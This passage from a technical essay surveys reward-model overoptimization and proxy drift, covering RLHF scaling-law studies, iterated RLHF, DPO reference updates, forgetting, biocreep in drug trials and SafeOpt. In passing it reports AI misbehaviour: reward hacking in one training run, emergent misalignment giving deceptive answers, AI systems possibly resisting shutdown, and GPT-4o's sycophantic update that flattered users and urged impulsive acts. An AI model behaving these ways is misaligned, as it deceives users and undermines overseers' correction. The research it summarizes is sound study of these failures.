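- In language-model training, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.
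- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. It can also stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be wet.

They trained policies with penalties of different strengths on different kinds of divergence. Action-level penalties, such as the usual KL penalty, compare the probabilities of actions in each state. The others compare how often the policies visit each state, or each state-action pair. The table gives the median true reward from five runs at the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

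| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
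| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its base policy. In glucose control, the usual action-level KL penalty prevented this drop but never beat the base policy at any of the 14 strengths tested. The state-action χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Most of that gain came from comparing states rather than from replacing KL with χ², since the state-action KL penalty did almost as well. The choice of χ² mattered more in the tomato environment.

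In language-model training, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small, but χ² was more reliable. In a separate test, a judge preferred the χ²-trained models' responses to the base policy's 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

The main weakness of these results is that choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which someone relying on a proxy may not be able to measure. In glucose control, the state-action χ² penalty beat the base policy at strengths from 0.005 to 0.025. The result was −93.3 at 0.0025 and −113.3 at 0.05, both worse than the base policy. At 0.05, the base policy should be the best policy under the penalized objective, but training evidently didn't find it. The method has to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, so the theorem's guarantee may not hold for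 the trained policy.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A limit on actions can fail even when the policy stays within it, as in glucose control. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, which saves money. No single dose looks unusual, but the effects build up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Suppose that a simplified patient's body removes 1% of any excess glucose each hour, and that each dose misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A new policy gives doses that are too small by 0.1 units on average. Each decision then differs from the base policy's by only 0.005 nats. But the excess glucose accumulates until it averages 10 units, where the 1% removed each hour equals the 0.1 units added. Under the base policy, glucose has a standard deviation of about 7 units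 around its target, so the new average is 1.4 standard deviations away. The divergence between the two distributions of glucose levels is about 1 nat, or 200 times the divergence of each decision.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that changing the formula for the action-level penalty can't solve this in general. For any divergence in a very broad family, and any scaling of it, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. In their construction, an agent occasionally moves from a good state to a bad one that it can't leave. Raising the chance of that move from 1% to 2% per step changes the policy by only about 0.004 nats, but increases the share of time the agent spends in the bad state from a half to two-thirds.

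The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response to a prompt. Each sequence of tokens leads to exactly one text, so a KL penalty on the tokens, summed over the response, equals the divergence between the distributions of texts. This equality generally fails once a model acts in an environment that responds unpredictably. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ as developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on their definition and also compares occupancy measures.

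## What language-model training shows as models move from their starting point

Theorems about total distance don't establish how soon a real reward model becomes misleading as a policy moves. Measuring this with human judges would be expensive, because detecting small changes in quality takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the human judges.

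They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models. Here the true objective U is the gold score and the proxy P is the smaller model's score, so both can be measured at every distance from the base policy.

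### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its KL divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d stands for √KL and U is zero at the base policy, two simple formulas fit the gold scores well:

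best-of-n: U = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: U = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors start to dominate. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy model, while β fell as the proxy grew, so the peak came at a larger divergence for larger proxies. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

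These curves average over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are far more erratic.

| Responses sampled | KL (nats) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 1.4 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
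| 30,000 | 9.3 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. A similar pattern appears without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. But a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results are only weak evidence for the exact formula.

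### What the curves can show about very short steps

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting point. As d shrinks, −ln d grows without limit, so the formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. Gao and colleagues point this out. The finite-slope formulas they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

The formula breaks down close to the starting point, as an example shows. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen for convenience rather than fitted. The curve peaks at about 20 nats, where the gold score is 1.8 standard deviations above its starting level. At 0.01 nats, the formula gives a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But if gold scores follow a normal distribution, no policy at that distance can gain more than √(2 × 0.01), or 0.14 standard deviations.

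A good fit to the formula is also no evidence of local validity, because the formula rises at first whenever β is positive, whatever the value of α. It could not describe a proxy that lowers U from the first step, as the nail factory's does. The measured gold scores did rise at first, which is better evidence, but only for the distances that Gao and colleagues measured. Best-of-n sampling doesn't get very close to the start. Its shortest step, with two samples, is 0.19 nats, almost ten times the divergence of the researcher who went from splitting half of all projects to splitting 60%.

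The gold score, like the ratio test, measures only a total, so it supports claim B where the curve is rising but is not evidence for or against claim A.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty towards the base policy, because they had found its results disappointing. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, however strong the penalty was. Its effect on the gold score was therefore the same as ending the training early, since both made the policy stop sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

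Without the penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as it did for the robot whose updates all went in the same direction. PPO's built-in limit on each update slowed this growth and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues did not know why. The observation supports the idea that short steps themselves help, although they did not set up an experiment to test this.

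"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also questions whether KL divergence measures the amount of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too high for another.

### How much distance the data can support

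The safe distance also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the reward models, but training four times on the same ones did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out a relationship between data and distance. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of responses, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Then

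gain in U ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the limit that holds for any normally distributed quantity. The other part comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't expect to do better than the best of those 2pM. The largest of N normal draws averages about σ√(2 ln N).

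Once the divergence K passes roughly ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain from moving the model. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only another 2.3 nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by about a tenth.

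Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, both for best-of-n sampling and for reweighting by proxy score. However, the theory requires rewards to be independent, and similar responses presumably have similar rewards.

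In both sets of experiments, a reward model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because human labels can differ from what people want. If labellers prefer responses that only look correct, the gold score will reward appearance too. If the proxy omits something that the labels also omit, collecting more comparisons won't correct it.

### New labels as the policy moves

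Developers usually train the proxy, a reward model, on outputs of the base policy and then use it to score a policy that is moving away from that base. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that such a reward model can misdirect every update after the first, even with unlimited labels on the base policy's outputs. Unless the reward model can represent human judgement exactly, its best fit to those outputs generally differs from its best fit to a later policy's outputs.

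The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the new outputs and train a new reward model. Training against a reward model based on human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and repeating the whole cycle is iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues estimate its benefit by splitting a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. If every new model is as good around its own starting policy as the first one was, and the distances add up, then

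U = k·(d/k)·(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain is βd·ln k, which grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues don't expect this to hold for rounds below some minimum distance, since it relies on an infinite slope at the start, which is impossible. The table compares their formula with one they rejected, d(α − β ln(1 + d)), whose slope is finite, again with α = 1 and β = 0.4. The total distance is d = 10, or 100 nats.

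| Rounds with a new reward model | Gain in U, fitted formula | Gain in U, finite slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 9.6 |

A gain of 19.2 is impossible if gold scores are normally distributed, because no policy at 100 nats can then gain more than 14.1. With a finite slope, the gain approaches αd = 10, and most of the improvement comes from the first few rounds. The improvement in both cases requires the new labels. If U depends only on the distance, a hundred short steps against the original reward model would end at the same distance with the first row's gain.

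In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected preferences for the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below zero. When each round restarted from the base policy, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. The proxies did best when trained on the labels from all rounds, which fits the earlier finding that more data delays overoptimization. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

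Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the base policy worked best. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, so they gave the new reward model little useful training data. Mixing the parameters of the old and new policies helped on average but could not restore the runs that had overoptimized most.

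Restarting resembles rejecting a failed step in a trust-region method. The first round ended well past the peak, so a better proxy there could only have given the direction of improvement from a bad position. Restarting avoided that problem but discarded whatever the policy had gained.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have tried to keep the proxy accurate without collecting new ones. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original labels but give more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. They periodically retrain the reward model with the new weights and recentre the KL penalty on the current policy.

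A gold model preferred forum-post summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With three stages of corrected training, this win rate rose to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a different training algorithm, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, around three percentage points.

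It is unclear how much of this came from reweighting the labels. Exact weights vary wildly, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only about 1.4% more, before a further adjustment. In a separate single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving the centre of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%. The remaining gain of about four points may be real, but repeated runs in the main experiment had a standard deviation of about two to three points.

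Two methods from 2026 let the reward model learn during training from responses it has labelled itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains a small part of the reward model to widen the gap between their scores.

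R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 31.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 30.2% to 38.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the same training using a frozen reward model. The reward model's agreement with held-out preference labels rose from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6%. The policies also moved further from their starting points, so the improvement did not come from staying close. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit.

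*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method, SAVE. It predicts an average score for each prompt, sorts the policy's responses into those above and below that average, ignores those close to it, and trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups. Average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 76.7% or 77.3%, depending on the policy that generated the responses. Continuing to train on a fixed set of preferences gave 76.4%. SAVE's gains were smaller when the policy stopped learning, which suggests that a policy that keeps learning exposes informative mistakes in the reward model.

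Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested R2M and found much less benefit than Huang and colleagues had. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate from 16.3% to 17.5% but lowered the raw win rate from 24.4% to 21.1%. The two groups used different reward models and judges, so their results don't contradict each other, but the larger gains Huang and colleagues found may not carry over to other setups.

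None of these three methods provides new information about the true objective. They can help a reward model apply what it already learned to unfamiliar responses. But if the model wrongly scores a flattering answer above an honest one, labels based on its scores will strengthen the mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues observed something similar with a simpler method that always separates the highest-scoring response from the lowest. When the two were equally good, the reward model learned superficial differences between them.

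### Why moving the centre can help

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, moving the centre of the KL penalty helped even with an outdated reward model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, report a similar benefit for methods that train directly on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, it measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. If this margin is m, the pair pushes on the policy with a weight proportional to

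1 / (1 + e^(βm))

where β sets how strongly the reference policy restrains training. The weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.018 when βm reaches 4. The margin can grow even if the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. In practice both often become less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flattening of the objective then makes this hard to reverse.

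Their remedy is to update the reference policy during training, either by blending in a share of the current policy after every step or by replacing the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. Replacement resets m to zero and the weight to 0.5. In a small artificial problem, updating the reference reduced the probability of responses outside the data, whereas ordinary DPO increased it.

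The updates also helped with real models. On summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO and by 14.3% and 15% for two related methods. GPT-4 scored a 2.8-billion-parameter model's responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. At the same divergence from the original policy, the model scored higher with the updates than without them.

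Gorbatovski and colleagues call their approach a trust region, but it doesn't measure the true function or build a new model at each new centre. The preference data stay the same, and the new centre changes how the optimizer uses them. Moving the centre also loosens the restraint on how far the policy moves overall, which helps if the original restraint stopped it before the peak. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty alone also improved PPO, though not as much as their full method.

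Wolf and colleagues' runs that continued from the last policy show the risk of moving the centre. Doing so seems to help while U is still rising but to make recovery harder once U has fallen.

### Abilities the reward did not mention

A gold score doesn't change when a model loses an ability that the training task never uses. Models often get worse at older tasks when they learn a new one, which researchers call forgetting. A developer who wanted to keep those older abilities can treat them as terms that the proxy objective omits.

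*RL's Razor* (2025) concludes that forgetting depends on the KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task, rather than on the training algorithm. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across several kinds of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. This is surprising because the measurement uses no prompts from the older tasks. The same measurement could let a developer estimate the damage to abilities that nobody had thought to test.

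The same work explains that reinforcement learning tends to forget less because it learns from the model's own outputs, which favours solutions close to the original policy. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and nine in ten of those correct answers are in a plain style and the rest in an ornate one. If training makes every answer correct but keeps those proportions, the policy moves ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. If the model instead learns to imitate a set of correct answers that are all ornate, it moves ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. Both policies get every answer right, so they receive the same task reward.

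*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link between divergence and the loss of other abilities. The correlation was 0.52 across all models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and noise in such estimates weakens a correlation. However, *Retaining by Doing* notes that the evidence for the stronger link comes mostly from synthetic tasks, and *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody knows whether that link holds for the largest models or why it exists.

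In both studies, reinforcement learning moved models less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused them to lose fewer abilities. Imitation caused less forgetting when the example answers came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the source of the data seems to matter as well as the algorithm. These results reasonably support a loose version of claim A, that omitted abilities usually change less when the policy moves less. However, the correlations do not limit how much an ability can change, and even the stronger one describes abilities on average rather than the single ability a developer may care about most.

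Narrow training can also change a model's behavior well outside the task. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a small set of selected questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code had the same flaws, so the harm did not depend only on which outputs the model learned to produce.

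A training set of 6,000 examples is small, but its size doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. The average divergence can also be small even when the policy has changed a lot on a few prompts. If the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, the average is 0.01 nats. Measuring divergence only on the new task could miss such a change completely.

### Step size at a fixed total distance

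None of these studies varies step length while holding total distance fixed, both with and without new labels. Only such a comparison would separate the benefit of small steps from the benefits of staying close to the starting point and correcting the proxy. For example, one could train copies of a policy to 20 nats from the starting point in 10, 100 or 1,000 updates, some against the original reward model and others with new labels collected along the way. Based on the calculus of short steps, going from 100 updates to 1,000 without new labels should change little.

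The closest evidence comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who let the policy train on 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples before each update of the reward model. The longest interval gave the best final gold score and the best score for a given divergence, the opposite of what we would expect if small steps were safer. But their method restarts the network that predicts future reward whenever it updates the reward model, and they suspect that this network is inaccurate just after a restart. If so, frequent updates would do worse whether or not small steps are safer. The reward model also received no new labels at any interval.

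Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced the reference policy at intervals between 32 and 1,024 training steps. An interval of 512 gave a statistically significant improvement over DPO on both of their datasets. The interval sets how often the reference policy, the centre in the trust-region analogy, moves, not how far the trained policy moves in one step, and the runs could end at different distances from the starting model.

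## Many small steps: accumulated change and the role of feedback

Experiments on language models have not separated the benefit of short steps from the benefit of correcting errors between them, but a small calculation can. Suppose the university department checks every paper before submitting it, using a routine that suits ten papers a year. As the number of papers moves away from ten, the routine fits less well and research loses 0.1Δ² points, where Δ is the gap between the current number of papers and the number the routine suits. This fit is an omitted term that starts at its best value.

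Going from 10 papers to 20 in one jump costs 0.1 × 10² = 10 points. Adding one paper at a time costs just as much if nobody touches the routine. The first extra paper costs 0.1 points, the second 0.3 and the tenth 1.9, and together they cost 10. But if the department adjusts the routine after each extra paper, every step starts from a gap of zero and costs only 0.1 points, which makes 1 point in total. For a loss of k·Δ² and a distance D covered in N equal steps, the totals are

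without correction: k·D²

with correction after every step: N·k·(D/N)² = k·D²/N

The steps are equally short in both cases, so the whole saving comes from the corrections.

A term that already has a slope at the start doesn't benefit in this way. If each extra paper also takes half a point's worth of time from teaching, ten papers take 5 points, whether the department adds them one by one or all at once. Restoring the teaching then requires recovering all 5 points.

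Corrections are also disruptive. If each change to the routine loses 0.1 points, the total loss with N steps is 10/N + 0.1N points. This is lowest at ten steps, where it is 2 points. With a hundred steps it is 10.1 points, the same as for a single jump followed by one correction.

Corrections don't have to be perfect. If each one closes only half of the gap, the gap just before a correction settles at two papers instead of one. It matters more that the department knows which routine suits the current workload, because if it aims only to do about as well as last time, the losses can add up again.

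### Limits that move with the state

Suppose the head of department approves any yearly change that preserves at least 95% of the previous year's quality. Quality could then fall to about 60% of its original level in ten years and about 36% in twenty, without breaking the rule in any year. If the head always compared quality with the first year's instead, quality could never fall below 95% of its original level.

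Limits on harm compound in the same way. A quantilizer can guarantee that no action becomes more than twice as likely as under its base policy, so the expected harm at most doubles. But if developers use each resulting policy as the base policy for the next round, the limit after ten rounds is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the original expected harm. An accident that had a one-in-a-million chance could then have a chance of about one in a thousand.

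If the total increase over ten rounds must stay within a factor of two, each round can allow an increase of only about 7%. With a hundred rounds, the limit falls to about 0.7% per round. Harm reaches these limits only if every round favours the same harmful action, which is more likely when every round optimizes the same proxy.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this kind of drift biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, it is usually unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with an existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they accept a new drug that is slightly less effective, within a set margin, perhaps because it is safer or easier to take. If each new drug then becomes the comparator for the next, the small losses could add up until researchers accept a drug that doesn't work.

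Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials to see how often this happens, running 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions. The first trial compared an effective drug with a placebo. Patients on the placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of treated patients, a hazard ratio of 1.5. Each of the other ten trials compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to retain at least half of the older drug's benefit over placebo. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted the series in which an ineffective drug (a hazard ratio of 1.10 or less) or a harmful one (below 1) was approved. The table gives the highest rates they found when new drugs came from a population that stayed the same over time and the comparator was the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit.

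| Assumption | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Same decline, and the analysis ignores uncertainty in earlier estimates | 48% | 36% |

With constant effects, most combinations produced few or no such approvals, so accepting slightly worse drugs does not automatically cause biocreep. The test in the simulation estimates each new drug's benefit over placebo by adding up the differences along the chain of trials and allowing for the uncertainty in each one. Treating the latest comparator's estimated benefit as exact removes this protection, and the last row shows the results.

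Which drugs companies choose to develop also matters. In one setting where the share of patients who could benefit was falling, no series approved an ineffective drug when new drugs came from a fixed population. When new drugs instead resembled the current comparator but were slightly weaker on average, 23% of series approved an ineffective drug, even with the correct analysis. The second case resembles an optimizer searching around its latest state.

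Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked more closely at one setting where 19 of the 1,000 series approved an ineffective drug. The first such approval typically came in the ninth trial. In these series, the placebo trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit more than in the other series, which made every later test easier to pass. The reliability of a chain of comparisons therefore depends on the measurement it starts from.

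Poor data can also hide a loss. In many trials, some patients switch from their assigned drug to the other one, which makes the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) simulated four successive treatments that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. The first had a 2% chance of being accepted when every patient took the assigned treatment, but even the fourth had a 7% chance when 30% of each group switched.

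The proposed remedies either bring back the original baseline or avoid the chain of comparisons. According to *Through the looking glass*, the European Medicines Agency has suggested including a placebo group wherever possible, but this is often unethical. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted margin at least partly on the comparator's own placebo trials. For researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all candidate lengths in one trial instead of using each newly accepted length as the control for the next.

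### The cost of detecting a small loss

Small losses are hard to detect because the precision of an estimate improves only with the square root of the amount of data. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's trials, researchers compare drugs by the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and the estimate has a standard error of about 2/√n after n bad outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the standard error is 0.2, so a difference of 0.4 (about the first drug's entire benefit) is two standard errors. For a difference one-tenth as large, 0.04, to be two standard errors, the trial needs a hundred times as many outcomes, or 10,000.

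Suppose each of ten new drugs is worse than the one before by 0.04, so the last drug has lost nearly all the benefit. Researchers test each drug against its predecessor using 100 outcomes and a 2.5% false-alarm rate. Each test has about a 4% chance of detecting the loss. The chance that at least one of the ten tests raises an alarm is about 33%, but it would be 22% even if none of the drugs were worse.

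Comparing the last drug directly with the first works much better. A trial with 100 outcomes has about a 52% chance of detecting the total loss of 0.4, and a trial with 1,000, the total used in the ten small trials, would almost certainly detect it. Adding up the ten separate estimates works poorly because their errors accumulate, giving the sum a standard error of about 0.63, which is larger than the loss.

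This limits how much corrections can help the department. Suppose nobody can detect a loss smaller than 2.5 points. The department then adjusts its checking routine only when the gap reaches five papers, which happens twice as output rises from 10 papers to 20. The total loss is 5 points, even if output grows by a tenth of a paper at a time. Beyond a certain point, smaller steps no longer reduce the loss, because the number of corrections depends on what people can detect.

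Comparing with the original baseline requires keeping it available. Software developers can store an old version of a model and run it again years later, but a department can't return to how it used to be for a trial. The comparison also has to include the term that the proxy omits.

### Stopping when the true objective falls

Neth's "chill optimization" is to stop the optimizer when U starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's update rule, it doesn't require anyone to compare the sensitivities of different attributes.

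Neth acknowledges that the procedure may never reach the best state and that U may end up lower than at the start. But if somebody notices that U is declining, the procedure stops the decline before it goes much further.

The first difficulty is that feedback is delayed. In the earlier example, where each extra paper lowers average significance by half a point, the department's research success peaks at 112.5 points with 15 papers a year. Suppose the department starts at 10 papers, adds one each year, and learns how successful each year's research was only after four years. By the time it learns that 16 papers were worse than 15, it is publishing 20, and success is back to its starting level of 100.

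Adding half a paper every six months barely helps, because the department still reaches 19.5 papers before it learns of the decline. Adding half a paper a year does help, because the department learns of the decline at 17.5 papers, with success at about 109. When feedback is slow, the speed of change matters more than the size of each step.

It can also be hard to tell why U has fallen. Neth points out that optimizing the proxy may be doing good while opponents or natural disasters do greater harm. Such events can also change conditions so that the proxy is no longer locally valid. A control group helps identify the cause, since outside events affect both groups. This is the main strength of a drug trial, but governments often can't keep part of a country on the old policy.

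People may also be unable to stop even when they know they should. In public policy, they may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing proxy. An AI system may resist being switched off, and Neth mentions some evidence of this in current language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. He still thinks that getting AI systems to accept being switched off is arguably more tractable than constructing an optimal proxy for every state. That seems right for systems whose faults are visible, but if people notice a harm late or never, they won't know when to switch the system off.

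### Feedback with a guarantee

SafeOpt extends a safe region step by step, using measured feedback to guarantee safety. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems where a single bad trial is unacceptable. One example is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help patients recover from an injury, where some settings could be painful.

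SafeOpt needs at least one setting that people already know to be safe, and a threshold h below which the true score must never fall. It then repeats these steps:

1. Use all measurements so far to calculate a range for each setting that very probably contains its true score.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if its score must be at least h, given the lower end of the range at some setting already in the set and a limit L on how steeply scores can change.
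3. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help extend the safe set, try the one with the widest range.

If the lower end of the range at a safe setting is ℓ, every setting within a distance of (ℓ − h)/L of it is safe too. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 3 and a slope limit of 0.5, a score of 4.5 made every setting within 3 units safe. If noisy measurements only establish that the score is at least 3.5, the safe distance shrinks to 1 unit. SafeOpt can therefore move further as more measurements narrow the range, and it doesn't rely on small steps being safe just because they are small.

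Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every trial stays at or above the threshold. After enough trials, SafeOpt also finds a setting whose score is within ε of the best it can reach safely. It won't cross an unsafe region, so it can miss much better settings on the other side. The number of trials in the guarantee grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so ten times the precision takes at least a hundred times as many trials, much as in the drug trials.

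This is a strong form of claim C, that harm stays below a known bound. It doesn't establish claim B, because a trial can lower the score from 5 to 3.1 without breaking the rule. The guarantee also requires noisy measurements of U itself, correct assumptions about its smoothness, and trials that leave no lasting effects. Sui and colleagues consider only decisions that do not change the state of the system, so one trial can't make the next more dangerous. Publication targets do change the state of a department, because each year's habits carry over into the next.

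Practical versions of SafeOpt often lack the guarantee as well. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the theoretical ranges are often so wide that the algorithm would hardly explore. Programmers therefore replace them with a fixed number of standard deviations, such as two or three. In one test with two standard deviations, the true function left its range at some point in about 27% of the data sets. In another experiment, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function.

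One remedy is to calculate narrower ranges that are still valid. The other is an algorithm from Fiedler and colleagues that needs only limits on the slope and the noise. However, engineers can't safely estimate the slope limit by trial and error, because those trials would already have to be safe. If an occasional failure does little damage, as when a robot falls over without breaking, Fiedler and colleagues recommend other methods that allow some failures and riskier exploration.

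### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is an example of correction after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it in detail. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

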